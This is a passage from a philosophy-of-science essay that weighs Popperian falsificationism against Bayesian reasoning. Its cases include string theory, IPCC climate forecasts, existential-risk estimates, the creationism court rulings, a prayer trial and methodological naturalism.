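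Copies of the gamblers in other worlds will see different results, and some will reject the better law. Deutsch accepts this because he thinks no method can guarantee that people will find the truth. A more serious objection is that his conclusion depends on the rules of rational choice. A critic can ask why someone who knows that both results will happen should care more about one than the other, and Deutsch answers only by defending those rules. Popper needed a similar convention for probability statements. Deutsch thinks many-worlds theory can do without that convention, but he still leaves scientists to judge how long a run of results must be before it needs explaining.

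Many-worlds theory can also be tested more directly, at least in principle. Some rival theories hold that the many possibilities physically collapse into one during a measurement. Deutsch describes interference experiments that bring the separate possibilities back together. These would always give the same result if many-worlds theory is right but varying results if there is a collapse, so a single different result would refute many-worlds theory in the ordinary Popperian way.

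### Belief or further work

Falsificationists can accept most of what string theorists do. Popper valued bold ideas that nobody could yet test, and falsificationists can treat the lack of alternatives to string theory as a reason to develop it further or to look harder for rivals. But they cannot conclude from that lack that string theory is probably viable, just as they would not conclude from the 1919 eclipse observations that general relativity is probably viable.

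Dawid thinks that what to work on cannot be separated from what to believe. He argues that purely strategic reasons, such as one theory being easier to develop, decide the matter only when the options are about equally promising, and that the best reason to spend a career on a theory is that it is likely to be viable. This overstates the connection, because an unlikely theory can deserve more effort than a likely one if its success would matter more, though a Bayesian would still want a rough idea of how unlikely the theory was.

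*Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) helps show where Bayesians and falsificationists disagree. Judgements about simplicity or fine tuning can change how much credence physicists give each theory, and therefore which theories they pursue, without changing which theories fit the data. Bayesians can accept both steps, whereas falsificationists use the judgements directly to decide what to pursue and deny that the credence is warranted.

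Bayesians can disagree with Dawid about string theory. They may think, as in the hard-problem example, that a failed search for alternatives raises its probability by only three percentage points. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, argues that relying too much on such evidence makes science less reliable, and that string theory illustrates the danger. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument*, adds that the proof begs the question, because it will not convince an empiricist who does not already accept non-empirical confirmation. Empiricists must accept the conclusion if they accept all five assumptions, but they may well reject the assumption that a failed search is linked to the number of alternatives.

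Dawid compares string theory to the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and says that a high probability is worth knowing even if nobody can settle whether the theory is true. But palaeontologists had evidence such as shocked quartz, and they knew what produces it. String theorists mostly have facts about their own search, and it is much harder to say how probable those facts would be if the theory were wrong. A Bayesian who accepts Dawid's argument may still tell the public that string theory has a good chance of being viable. A falsificationist can recommend funding the same research, but would describe the theory only as a promising conjecture that nobody has been able to test.

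## Forecasts of events without precedent

A government can fund research on string theory without deciding whether the theory is true. It can't as easily put off judging climate forecasts, because it has to decide now how high to build sea walls and how far to cut emissions. Many of these forecasts are about conditions nobody has recorded.

### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) states its forecasts in fixed terms, which Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) define in *Climate Change 2021*, the panel's summary for policymakers. One set of terms rates confidence as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Norton explains that the rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far it agrees. The other set expresses likelihood as a probability, based on statistics, models or expert judgement.

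| Term | Probability | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |
| Extremely likely | at least 95% | Extremely unlikely | at most 5% |
| Very likely | at least 90% | Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Likely | at least 66% | Unlikely | at most 33% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% | About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |

For example, the panel considers it likely that the Arctic Ocean will be practically free of ice in at least one September before 2050. "Practically free" means less than a million square kilometres of ice, about 15 per cent of the September average in 1979–88. The panel considers global warming extremely likely to exceed 2°C this century if greenhouse gas emissions follow an intermediate path, and extremely unlikely to do so if they follow the lowest path it studied.

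Both forecasts are conditional. The panel gives the first for all five of its emissions scenarios and the second for only one, and it stays neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios. Popper thought most scientific predictions have this "if … then" form. But he would have had trouble with the word "likely". If the Arctic still has plenty of ice every September until 2050, that will not refute the first forecast, because "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance of that outcome.

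Norton thinks the panel's practice is plainly inductive. Its full report of nearly 2,400 pages mentions Popper in only one sentence, which is about the values scientists use to judge theories. Norton argues that governments need forecasts that are likely to be true, and that the panel could hardly persuade them to act on forecasts merely because nobody has refuted them yet. This is Salmon's objection to corroboration, applied to policy. Deutsch would answer that governments should act on the best explanation, which is that people are warming the planet, since its rivals have failed under criticism. That may be enough for deciding whether to cut emissions at all. But an engineer designing a sea wall also needs to know how probable various sea levels are, and corroboration doesn't provide those probabilities because it grades theories, not events.

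### Predicting what people will know

Popper had a separate argument against some long-range forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, the belief that social scientists should predict the course of history and can do so by discovering its laws or trends. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument in five steps:

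1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that predicts history as theoretical physics predicts events in nature.
5. So historicists have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

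Popper considered step 2 decisive. If someone could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow, the discovery would already have been made. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, Deutsch gives the example of a person in 1900 forecasting how people would produce energy. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could be a source of power. Even someone who had somehow learned about nuclear power might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. That forecast would have failed because it left out the later movement against nuclear energy.

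Step 2 is convincing about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes predict that knowledge will grow, or how fast, without being able to predict what it will consist of. Physicists building the Large Hadron Collider did not know whether they would find the Higgs boson, but they had good reason to expect an answer within some years. A forecaster can also predict that a problem will still be unsolved next month without knowing its solution.

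Popper also said that his conclusion covers historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still predict what will happen under given conditions. The conclusion does not affect forecasts from stable laws either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper thought astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers know the laws, and they know that the conditions the laws require will hold.

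Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere and always, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. In Masrani's example, a child grows one foot in her first year and two in her second, and her parents conclude that she will be fifty feet tall at fifty. He argues that climate forecasts rely on laws of physics, whereas forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely only on trends, such as the falling price of computing power. Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had objected that the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree.

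Each of them is partly right. Physics connects emissions to warming, and nothing as reliable connects cheaper computers to a catastrophe. But how much carbon dioxide people emit in 2080 will depend on inventions nobody has made yet, so an unconditional forecast of the temperature in 2100 also depends on trends. Deutsch points out that even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody moves the planet.

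Forecasting is also difficult because humanity has only one history. The website Farnam Street quotes Popper's remark that someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, will not foresee that it becomes a butterfly. Biologists can predict the change because they have seen other caterpillars go through it.

### Numbers for catastrophes

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, in the next 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes his warning that these figures are not completely objective and show only the right order of magnitude.

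Deutsch told Walker that people should "absolutely not" use such figures to set priorities. He makes an exception where a good explanation supplies the probability, as it does for collisions with asteroids from the asteroid belt. He says nobody can estimate the probability for objects from elsewhere. That seems too strict, since geologists can count craters whatever made them. But there is no comparable record of past events for engineered diseases or AI. Zender quotes Deutsch's general rule that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", where new knowledge will make a significant difference.

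The past record does not give us a definite probability either. If we treat each year as a trial in Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that humanity dies out in the next century depends on when we start counting. It is 0.03 per cent if we count from the origin of our species about 300,000 years ago, and 55 per cent if we count from the first nuclear weapons about 80 years ago. Few people would accept either figure, and the rule gives no basis for choosing a starting point. Bayesians face the usual question of where priors come from, and here they have very little evidence to correct a bad one.

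Masrani (2020) objects most to comparing such numbers with measured ones. His target is a draft paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. In one of their examples, a donor assumes that:

- there is a 1 per cent chance of a world government in the next century;
- grants of $1 billion would raise well-being under it by 0.1 per cent;
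- there is a 0.1 per cent chance that this improvement would last until civilisation ends;
- 10<sup>15</sup> people are still to be born.

Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent of 10 million lives saved, or 100 lives per $10,000 donated. The same sum spent on malaria nets saves about three. But researchers estimated the figure for nets from data, while the donor made up the others. If there were 10<sup>13</sup> future people instead of 10<sup>15</sup>, the grants would save one life per $10,000, fewer than the nets. In a later draft, Greaves and MacAskill replaced this example with six scenarios, in which the number of future lives ranges from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>.

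Masrani also argues that probabilities for the future are undefined, because infinitely many futures are possible. In one, someone shouts "1", in another, "2", and so on. Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*, shares Masrani's worry about utopian thinking but calls his point about expected utility "off-base". The argument from infinitely many futures would also make the probabilities for a coin toss undefined, since people might shout any of those numbers during the toss. Yet heads still has a probability of 1/2, because we can sort all the possible futures into those with heads and those with tails.

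### Whether action implies a probability

Daniel replied that we have to quantify our uncertainty whether we like it or not. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. If it cares only about expected cost, the spending is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.2 per cent. A minister who refuses to estimate the risk still has to spend the money or keep it, and so acts as if the risk were either above or below that threshold. Bayesians conclude that it is better to state the estimate so that others can criticise it.

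A critical rationalist can answer that the minister's choice does not show that she knows the risk. She may have approved the spending because it would also help against lesser disasters, and the claim that it halves the risk may be another guess. Both points are sound, but the minister still needs some way to compare precautions, because she cannot pay for them all.

Bayesians can also represent the difference between a measured probability and a guess. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another, which may be heavily biased, has never been tossed. Under Laplace's rule, both have a probability of 0.5 of landing heads next time. If each then lands heads three times in a row, the probability stays at 0.50 for the first coin but rises to 0.80 for the second. But a calculation of expected value for a single decision uses only the 0.5, so Masrani's complaint is justified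 there. A table that lists figures for malaria nets and world government side by side doesn't show how much more easily the second figure could change.

The IPCC does not always give a numerical probability. It has a category for potentially high-impact outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known". Omitting the number is more honest than inventing one, but policymakers must then decide how much weight to give these outcomes.

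### A forecasting tournament

Bayesians also answer the charge that these numbers are untested by saying that we can test the people who produce them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October. Some were experts on particular risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

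*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups differed even more about AI. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

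Participants also answered dozens of shorter-range questions. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of these, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent probable happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Overconfident people fail this test, but it can be easy to pass. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score is a more demanding test. This forecaster would average 0.21, while one who always knew whether it would rain would score 0.

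A good record on short-range questions shows that a person weighs evidence sensibly and does not exaggerate. A bad record is a reason to distrust that person's long-range forecasts as well. But a good record is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. It takes many settled questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 1 per cent forecasts are right from one who should have said 6 per cent. Out of 100 such events, about one would happen in the first case and about six in the second, but extinction is a single event. The forecasts can also be scored only if humanity survives until 2100, in which case the expert's 6 per cent will score 0.0036 and the superforecaster's 1 per cent will score 0.0001, although both expected survival.

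The other reason is Popper's. Over two or three years, most of the relevant knowledge stays the same, but over 75 years people will discover things that no forecaster has considered. Researchers could learn how quickly accuracy declines by scoring forecasts after five, ten and twenty years, but extending that result to 2100 would mean assuming that the trend continues.

Deutsch expects forecasts of unprecedented events to be too gloomy, according to *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*. One reason might be that people can already see some of the dangers but not the solutions that others will invent. But new knowledge also creates dangers that nobody foresaw, as nuclear physics did, so it is hard to say in advance whether a forecast will be too gloomy or too hopeful.

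### Precautions open to correction

Critical rationalists would respond to a forecast of disaster by first criticising its causal story, not by advising people to ignore the danger. For example, some scientists think that a nuclear war would fill the upper atmosphere with smoke from burning cities, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests for years. No such war has happened, but researchers can check parts of the story, for instance by tracking how high the smoke from large forest fires rises and how long it stays there. If the smoke always came down within days, the story would face a serious objection, whatever probability anyone had given it.

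A Bayesian would want the same research. If she gives three successive steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.06. Evidence that cut the last probability to 0.03 would lower the probability of the sequence to 0.006.

For policy, Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as pursuing one specific goal at a time so that people can notice and correct unwanted effects. This works well for flood defences, which engineers can raise if the sea rises faster than expected. It works less well for disasters that leave nobody to learn from them, but people can still test their precautions beforehand. NASA did this in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

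Deutsch wants much more work on such countermeasures and on fundamental science, which can protect people from dangers they have not thought of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing beads from an urn that may contain a black bead, representing an invention that destroys civilisation. In his interview with Walker, Deutsch replied that every white bead drawn reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes people more resilient. He added that many earlier civilisations died for lack of knowledge and none from too much science.

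This is a reasonable conjecture, but it is also a forecast of what future knowledge will do, and by Deutsch's own rule no good explanation can supply such a forecast. If he is right that the past is no guide, the record of past civilisations cannot support it either. His advice also does not settle how to divide a limited budget between, say, watching for asteroids and preparing for pandemics. Even if there is a good explanation of how each disaster could happen, the minister would still have to judge which one is more probable.

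## The supernatural, naturalism and the status of scientific method

Whether scientists should study gods, spirits and miracles is more controversial than whether they should study unprecedented disasters, which hardly anyone doubts even though forecasters have little data about them. In 1998 the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that science "neither refutes nor supports" the existence of a deity. This fits methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists should consider only natural causes. Someone can accept this rule and still believe in God, because it does not imply metaphysical naturalism, the thesis that only natural things exist.

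Neither Popper's method nor Bayes' theorem contains a rule excluding the supernatural, and people can apply either to claims about miracles as well as claims about meteorites.

### Two court rulings

In 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring public schools to give "balanced treatment" to evolution and "creation science", which included a sudden creation from nothing, a worldwide flood, and an Earth only 6,000 to 20,000 years old. Federal district judge William Overton struck it down in *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed* (1982). He listed five characteristics of science, including tentative conclusions and falsifiability. He wrote that a theory is not scientific if it is "dogmatic, absolutist and never subject to revision". Since creation science was not science, Overton reasoned, the law's only real effect was to advance religion, which the US Constitution does not let the state do.

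The American philosopher Larry Laudan welcomed the verdict but thought the reasoning was wrong. He wrote that year that claims about a young Earth and a worldwide flood are testable and had failed the tests, and that calling them untestable protects them from the evidence against them. Overton's opinion lends Laudan some support. It cites a witness for the state, the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, who said that "no rational scientist" would believe the Earth is less than a million years old. That statement would make little sense if the claim had no testable consequences.

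Overton made a stronger objection when he criticised how creationists treat their claims, writing that they "start with a conclusion and refuse to change it regardless of the evidence". Popper also thought that people can treat a falsifiable theory unscientifically. But this is a fault in the people who defend the theory, and a teacher could present the same claims without it. The philosopher Michael Ruse, who had testified against the law, replied to Laudan that the Constitution bars state schools from teaching religion but not from teaching bad science. That explains why Overton wanted a definition of science, but it does not show that his definition was right.

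In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to make students aware of gaps in Darwin's theory and of alternatives such as intelligent design, the view that an intelligent designer produced some features of living things. Judge John Jones ruled against the board in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005). A blog post, The Panda's Thumb's *What the Dover Case Says* (2005), sets out his three reasons for denying that intelligent design is science:

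- It allows supernatural causes, which breaks a centuries-old "ground rule" of science.
- Its supporters treat evidence against evolution as evidence for design.
- Scientists have refuted its attacks on evolution.

Only the first reason depends on methodological naturalism. Jones added that intelligent design might be true all the same.

The second reason had come up in Arkansas too. The state had argued that life was extremely unlikely to arise by chance, and that this was evidence for a creator. Overton answered that there are more than two theories. Wickramasinghe, for example, thought that comets had brought life to Earth. Suppose someone gives chance chemistry a probability of 0.5, special creation 0.01, and all other explanations together 0.49. If she then rules out chance chemistry, the probability of special creation rises only to 0.02.

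Neither ruling was binding outside its own district, but Education Week (2005) reported that legal observers expected the Dover decision to influence other courts and school boards. The US Supreme Court considered the Arkansas ruling in *Edwards v. Aguillard* and reached a similar decision, according to the National Center for Science Education's page *McLean v. Arkansas*.

### A trial of prayer

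In *Can Science Test Supernatural Worldviews?*, the neuroscientist Yonatan Fishman rejects Jones's first reason. He calls a claim testable if there can be evidence of any kind for or against it, and uses Bayes' theorem to argue that many supernatural claims meet this condition.

One of his examples is a 2006 trial of prayer for 1,802 heart-bypass patients. In one group of 604, strangers prayed for the patients, who did not know whether they were being prayed for, and 315 (52 per cent) had complications. In a second group of 597, for whom the strangers did not pray, 304 (51 per cent) had complications. Patients in a third group knew that people were praying for them and did worse, possibly because the news made them anxious.

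We can compare the likelihood of this result if prayer does nothing with its likelihood if prayer helps by specific amounts. In groups of this size, the difference between the two percentages has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points from chance alone.

| Claim | Bayes factor in favour of no effect | Probability of the claim, if it started at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer prevents complications in 10 patients out of 100 | 1,800 | 0.0006 |
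| In 5 out of 100 | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| In 1 out of 100 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

The trial nearly rules out a large benefit but provides almost no evidence against a small one. The trial could also have favoured prayer. If 10 per cent fewer of the prayed-for patients had suffered complications, the Bayes factor would have been about 400 in favour of the first claim. That would have raised a prior of one in a million to only about 1 in 2,500, and people would have had to consider fraud and errors in the trial before miracles. This calculation makes precise the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark, quoted by Fishman, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

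Fishman reasons in the same way about everyday observations. People once thought that God punished the wicked with lightning, and some condemned Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod for interfering, but lightning turned out to strike good and bad people alike. Brain damage can destroy particular memories or change someone's personality, which is surprising if an immaterial soul carries memory and personality. The second case is weaker than the first, because a believer can say that the soul needs a working brain while the body is alive, as a pianist needs a piano. Brain damage would then have these effects even if people have souls.

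### When a likelihood has no definite value

Supernatural hypotheses are often much vaguer than the claims in the table. "God sometimes answers prayers, for reasons nobody can know" assigns no particular probability to the trial's result. Fishman and the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a later paper that such a hypothesis is penalized for fitting every result, as the Vulcan hypothesis was for being adjustable. But Costa could at least represent Vulcan's possible effects with a bell curve, and there is no agreed curve for God's possible actions.

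Believers can also make the hypothesis fit the evidence exactly. According to the Omphalos hypothesis, God created the world recently, complete with fossils and other signs of age. It makes the geological evidence as probable as the usual account does, so no fossil can count against it. Fishman and Boudry respond by giving hypotheses with longer descriptions lower prior probabilities. They measure a hypothesis's shortest description in binary digits and halve its prior for each extra digit. A hypothesis that needs ten more digits than its rival therefore starts out about 1,000 times less probable. They consider "God did it" extremely long, because to explain the world it must include a description of everything God did.

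However, the length of a description depends on the language, as "grue" shows. Richard Dawkins and Richard Swinburne also disagree about how simple God is. Dawkins argues that a mind able to design a universe must be extremely complex, whereas Swinburne thinks that unlimited power and knowledge make God a very simple hypothesis. Fishman and Boudry's rule makes the disagreement more precise but does not settle it.

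The American philosopher Elliott Sober has a more specific objection, which concerns intelligent design. To say how probable the human eye is if someone designed it, we need auxiliary assumptions about what the designer wanted and could do. This probability is 1 if we assume that the designer wanted eyes exactly like ours, and 0 if we assume that the designer wanted something different. Sober therefore requires independent reasons for these assumptions. We have such reasons when we infer a watchmaker from a watch, because we know a lot about people and what they make.

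Fishman and Boudry reply that we can recognise the work of an intelligent agent without knowing its plans, because we have seen what such agents produce. They add that the design argument was reasonable before Darwin and lost its force when biologists found a better explanation. But the only agents whose work we have seen are humans and other animals, so we could recognise an unknown designer's work this way only by assuming that the designer resembles them.

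Sober's objection also works against some arguments for atheism. Fishman points out that the nerve to the human voice box runs down into the chest and back up, a detour no competent engineer would have planned. This counts against a designer only if we assume the designer cared about short nerves. The prayer trial is less open to this objection, because many believers already held that God heals people in answer to prayer. They could still say that God declines to take part in experiments, but that assumption is ad hoc if they adopt it only after a trial fails.

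The philosopher Martin Mahner thinks scientists must presuppose metaphysical naturalism. If spirits existed, they could tamper with instruments, or with the minds of the people reading them, so nobody could trust an experiment. Fishman and Boudry answer that a god who could intervene need not do so often, and that advanced aliens could tamper with experiments too. They treat methodological naturalism as a provisional policy. Scientists look for natural causes first because supernatural explanations have failed so often, and they should change the policy if the evidence changes. This seems the better view, since Mahner's would require scientists to keep denying that spirits exist even if Catholic prayers, and no others, reliably regrew amputated limbs.

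A rule against supernatural causes would also be hard to enforce, because nobody has clearly defined which causes count as supernatural. A programmer in another universe who created ours might count as a god or as a kind of engineer. Robert Pennock, a philosopher who defends methodological naturalism, says that if ghosts turned out to obey natural laws, we would have learned something new about nature. On that definition, scientists can never find anything supernatural, but only because people would call whatever they found natural.

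### What a falsificationist can grant

A follower of Popper can agree with Laudan that the claims about the age of the Earth and the flood are falsifiable and false. She can also accept that the prayer trial counts against a large benefit. Because the claim that prayer helps is statistical, though, the investigators must have decided beforehand which results they would treat as a refutation.

Many religious claims do not rule out any observation. Popper made up the example that an all-powerful, all-knowing personal spirit exists and is present everywhere. He classed this claim as metaphysical, like "there are white ravens". People can still criticise it, for instance by asking whether it is compatible with the amount of suffering in the world.

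Unlike Fishman, she would deny that a successful trial made the power of prayer any more probable. Popper especially distrusted favourable evidence in this area. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, he mentions the "stupendous mass of empirical evidence" that astrologers have collected from horoscopes and biographies, which did not make astrology a science. A Bayesian would agree about astrology, but on the grounds that the evidence would be about as probable if the stars had no influence.

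### Rules as conventions

Jones wrote that scientists keep to natural explanations "by definition and by convention". Popper thought that all rules of scientific method are conventions. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he rejects what he calls the naturalistic view of method, that methodology is an empirical science which studies how scientists behave. Anyone who studies scientists first has to decide who counts as one. Hansson, for example, studied papers in *Nature*, and would have reached different conclusions by studying an astrology magazine. Popper complained that people who hold the naturalistic view think they have discovered a fact about science when they have only proposed a convention, which may then turn into a dogma.

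Popper compared the rules of method to the rules of chess. His supreme rule is that the other rules must not protect any scientific statement from falsification. To choose between two sets of rules, such as one with a principle of induction and one without, he asked whether the principle leads to contradictions, whether it helps, and whether anyone needs it. He rejected induction on these grounds, and said he was not relying on the claim that scientists never use it.

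Popper also suggested that some metaphysical doctrines are really rules of method stated as claims about the world. The belief that every event has a cause, for example, expresses the rule that scientists should not stop looking for causes. One could treat naturalism similarly, as advice to keep looking for natural causes even when a miracle seems to be the only explanation left. This advice is sensible, but it does not imply that the search will succeed.

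People can adopt any rules of method they like, so Popper needs a reason to prefer his. Nola and Sankey, in *A Selective Survey of Theories of Scientific Method*, point out that he had none to give conventionalists, who protect established theories from refutation. He admitted that their aims were different from his and that he could avoid their method only by deciding not to use it. Elsewhere he said that scientists can judge his rules by comparing the consequences with their own idea of what they are trying to achieve, and that philosophers can judge them by whether they solve problems in the theory of knowledge. But this amounts to using his method to test itself.

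The comparison with chess is also imperfect, because people practised science long before Popper published his rules in 1934, whereas nobody played chess before it had rules. Oliva (2021), in *O convencionalismo metametodológico de Popper*, asks whether Popper's rules are constitutive, like those of chess, or regulative, like traffic rules, which govern something people already do. If they are regulative, they can be bad rules, and it seems experience could show this.

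Popper later came to judge accounts of scientific method against examples. In 1974 he listed cases of great science, such as the work of Kepler, Newton and Einstein, and disreputable theories, such as those of Marx, Freud and Adler. He held that an acceptable account of method had to include the first group and exclude the second. Lakatos preferred to rely on the judgements of leading scientists, and argued that Popper's method failed this kind of test because Newtonians, like Freudians, had not stated in advance what would make them give up their theory. As Nola and Sankey observe, Lakatos then needed a way to identify the leading scientists without using a theory of good method to choose them.

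### Learning about method from experience

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine rejected the idea that philosophers can judge science from outside. He proposed in 1969 that the theory of knowledge should become "a chapter of psychology". People receive a small amount of information through their senses and produce an enormous theory of the world, and psychologists can study how they do it.

Using psychology to justify science is circular, because psychologists rely on scientific method. Quine replied that the circle does no harm once people stop trying to derive science from something more certain. Unlike Salmon's crystal gazer, he did not offer the result as proof that his method was reliable. Psychologists can also discover faults in how people, including scientists, reason. But Nola and Sankey ask whether psychologists should study good reasoners or bad ones, and a description of how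 people form beliefs does not answer that. Quine later said that the theory of knowledge includes a kind of engineering, the study of how to reach a goal such as accurate prediction.

Laudan worked this idea out in detail in the 1980s. He read each rule of method as advice about how to reach a goal, and held that the advice is good if following it tends to achieve that goal. Historians can check this. For instance, medical researchers learned from experience that patients often feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so trials that hide who got the real drug give more reliable results. Laudan thought the historical record had already refuted some popular rules. One, close to a rule of Popper's, was that people who want reliable predictions should reject ad hoc hypotheses.

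Laudan at first tested accounts of method against intuitions about which episodes in the history of science were rational, much as the later Popper did. Sankey (2020), in *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism*, documents how Laudan came to reject this approach. He replaced it with an inductive rule: if one way of pursuing a goal has consistently worked and its rivals have not, people should expect it to work better in future. Because this test is inductive, Hume's problem applies to every rule that Laudan recommends.

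In practice, Laudan and his collaborators deduced consequences from proposed rules of method and compared those consequences with historical cases, rather than using this rule. They explained that hypothetical methods seemed to have been more successful in the past than inductive ones, which is itself an inductive argument.

Nola and Sankey point out that anyone who tries to justify a rule of method faces a circle or a regress, as in the trilemma. A critical rationalist can avoid both by not trying to justify any rule, and can still use Laudan's historical cases as criticism, because one clear failure refutes the claim that a rule always achieves its goal. But scientists have to choose which rules to use in future work, and a critical rationalist cannot say that rules with good records are more likely to work.

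Not all of scientific method is natural knowledge, however. Bayesians can prove from the mathematics of probability that surprising results support a theory more than expected ones. No historical study could overturn the proof, though it could show that scientists are bad at judging which results are surprising. Other parts of method may depend on assumptions about the universe. Maxwell's *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment* argues that scientists assume all disunified theories are false, and that the empirical method breaks down without some such assumption. For example, scientists never test a law of gravity that changes at midnight. Maxwell calls the assumption problematic, and a follower of Popper should at least want scientists to state it, so that people can criticise it.

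### Trial and error from the amoeba to Einstein

Although Popper denied that methodology is a natural science, he later gave a largely biological account of knowledge. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he wrote that all organisms, from the amoeba to Einstein, learn by trying solutions to a problem and eliminating those that fail, which leaves them with new problems. An amoeba may die with its mistaken expectation, whereas Einstein could put a theory into words, look for its faults, and discard it if it failed. *Some Reflections on Popper's Approach to Rationality and Its Implications* (2015) distinguishes two notions of rationality in Popper's work, one from this evolutionary theory and the other from his proposals for the social sciences.

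In *Fallibility and Rationality*, Kelly (2012) uses biology to defend critical rationalism. Genomes had to contain a kind of knowledge about how to build creatures with experiences and beliefs, and this knowledge grew without anything like confirmation. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks knowledge cannot grow without justification. But it does not help the woman on the tenth floor, because natural selection fits organisms to past conditions, and many species died out when conditions changed.

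Bayesians can also claim evolution as an example. Suppose that 20 per cent of the moths in a wood are dark, and that 60 per cent of dark moths and 30 per cent of pale ones survive the year. A third of the survivors will then be dark. If a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a prior of 0.2, and the evidence has a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, the posterior is also a third. Moths do not weigh evidence, but since the same equation describes selection and Bayesian updating, it is hard to argue that selection shows how learning can happen without anything like confirmation.

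Some recent writers therefore describe Popper as a naturalist. *Karl Popper and the Open Future of the Philosophy of Science* (Shan, 2026) includes a chapter by the Spanish philosopher Ángeles Perona on Popper's "naturalistic fallibilism", which she presents as an optimistic response to human cognitive vulnerability. In *Pessimistic Fallibilism and Cognitive Vulnerability*, her example of a pessimistic fallibilist is the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who wanted to replace the ideal of objectivity with solidarity. The word "naturalistic" suits Popper's views in 1972 better than his views in 1934, but the earlier and later views are compatible. Even if biologists discover that people learn by trial and error, people must still decide how severely to test their theories. If Popper had used biology to prove that his rules are right, he would have faced the same circularity as Quine.

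### Whether naturalism is true

Metaphysical naturalism is not falsifiable, because a naturalist can always say that an apparent miracle has a natural cause that nobody has found yet. Popper would therefore have called it metaphysical, but he thought people could argue rationally about metaphysics and did so himself. The New York Review of Books describes his *Postscript* to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* as a defence of metaphysical realism against idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. He also thought that minds had evolved but were not purely physical. He complained of "promissory materialism", the promise, still unkept but impossible to refute, that scientists will one day explain the mind in physical terms.

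For Bayesians, naturalism is a hypothesis with a probability, and Fishman thinks the history of science has raised that probability. People once gave supernatural explanations of disease, lightning and comets, and scientists later found natural ones. Suppose there have been 50 such cases and no exceptions. Under the formula for universal laws, an initial probability of 0.5 that everything has a natural cause would rise to 0.98, and an initial probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.34.

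This calculation assumes that an exception would have shown up in the record. But if scientists refuse to consider supernatural causes, they will never report one, whether or not any exist. The record is still some evidence for naturalism, because scientists might have found no explanation at all, and many of the natural explanations they found led to vaccines and forecasts that work. It would be much stronger evidence if they had also given supernatural explanations a chance to succeed. A falsificationist has a similar reason to object to excluding supernatural causes, since naturalism has not survived criticism if nobody was allowed to look for a counterexample. So naturalists who want to appeal to the success of science should want scientists to test reports of miracles.
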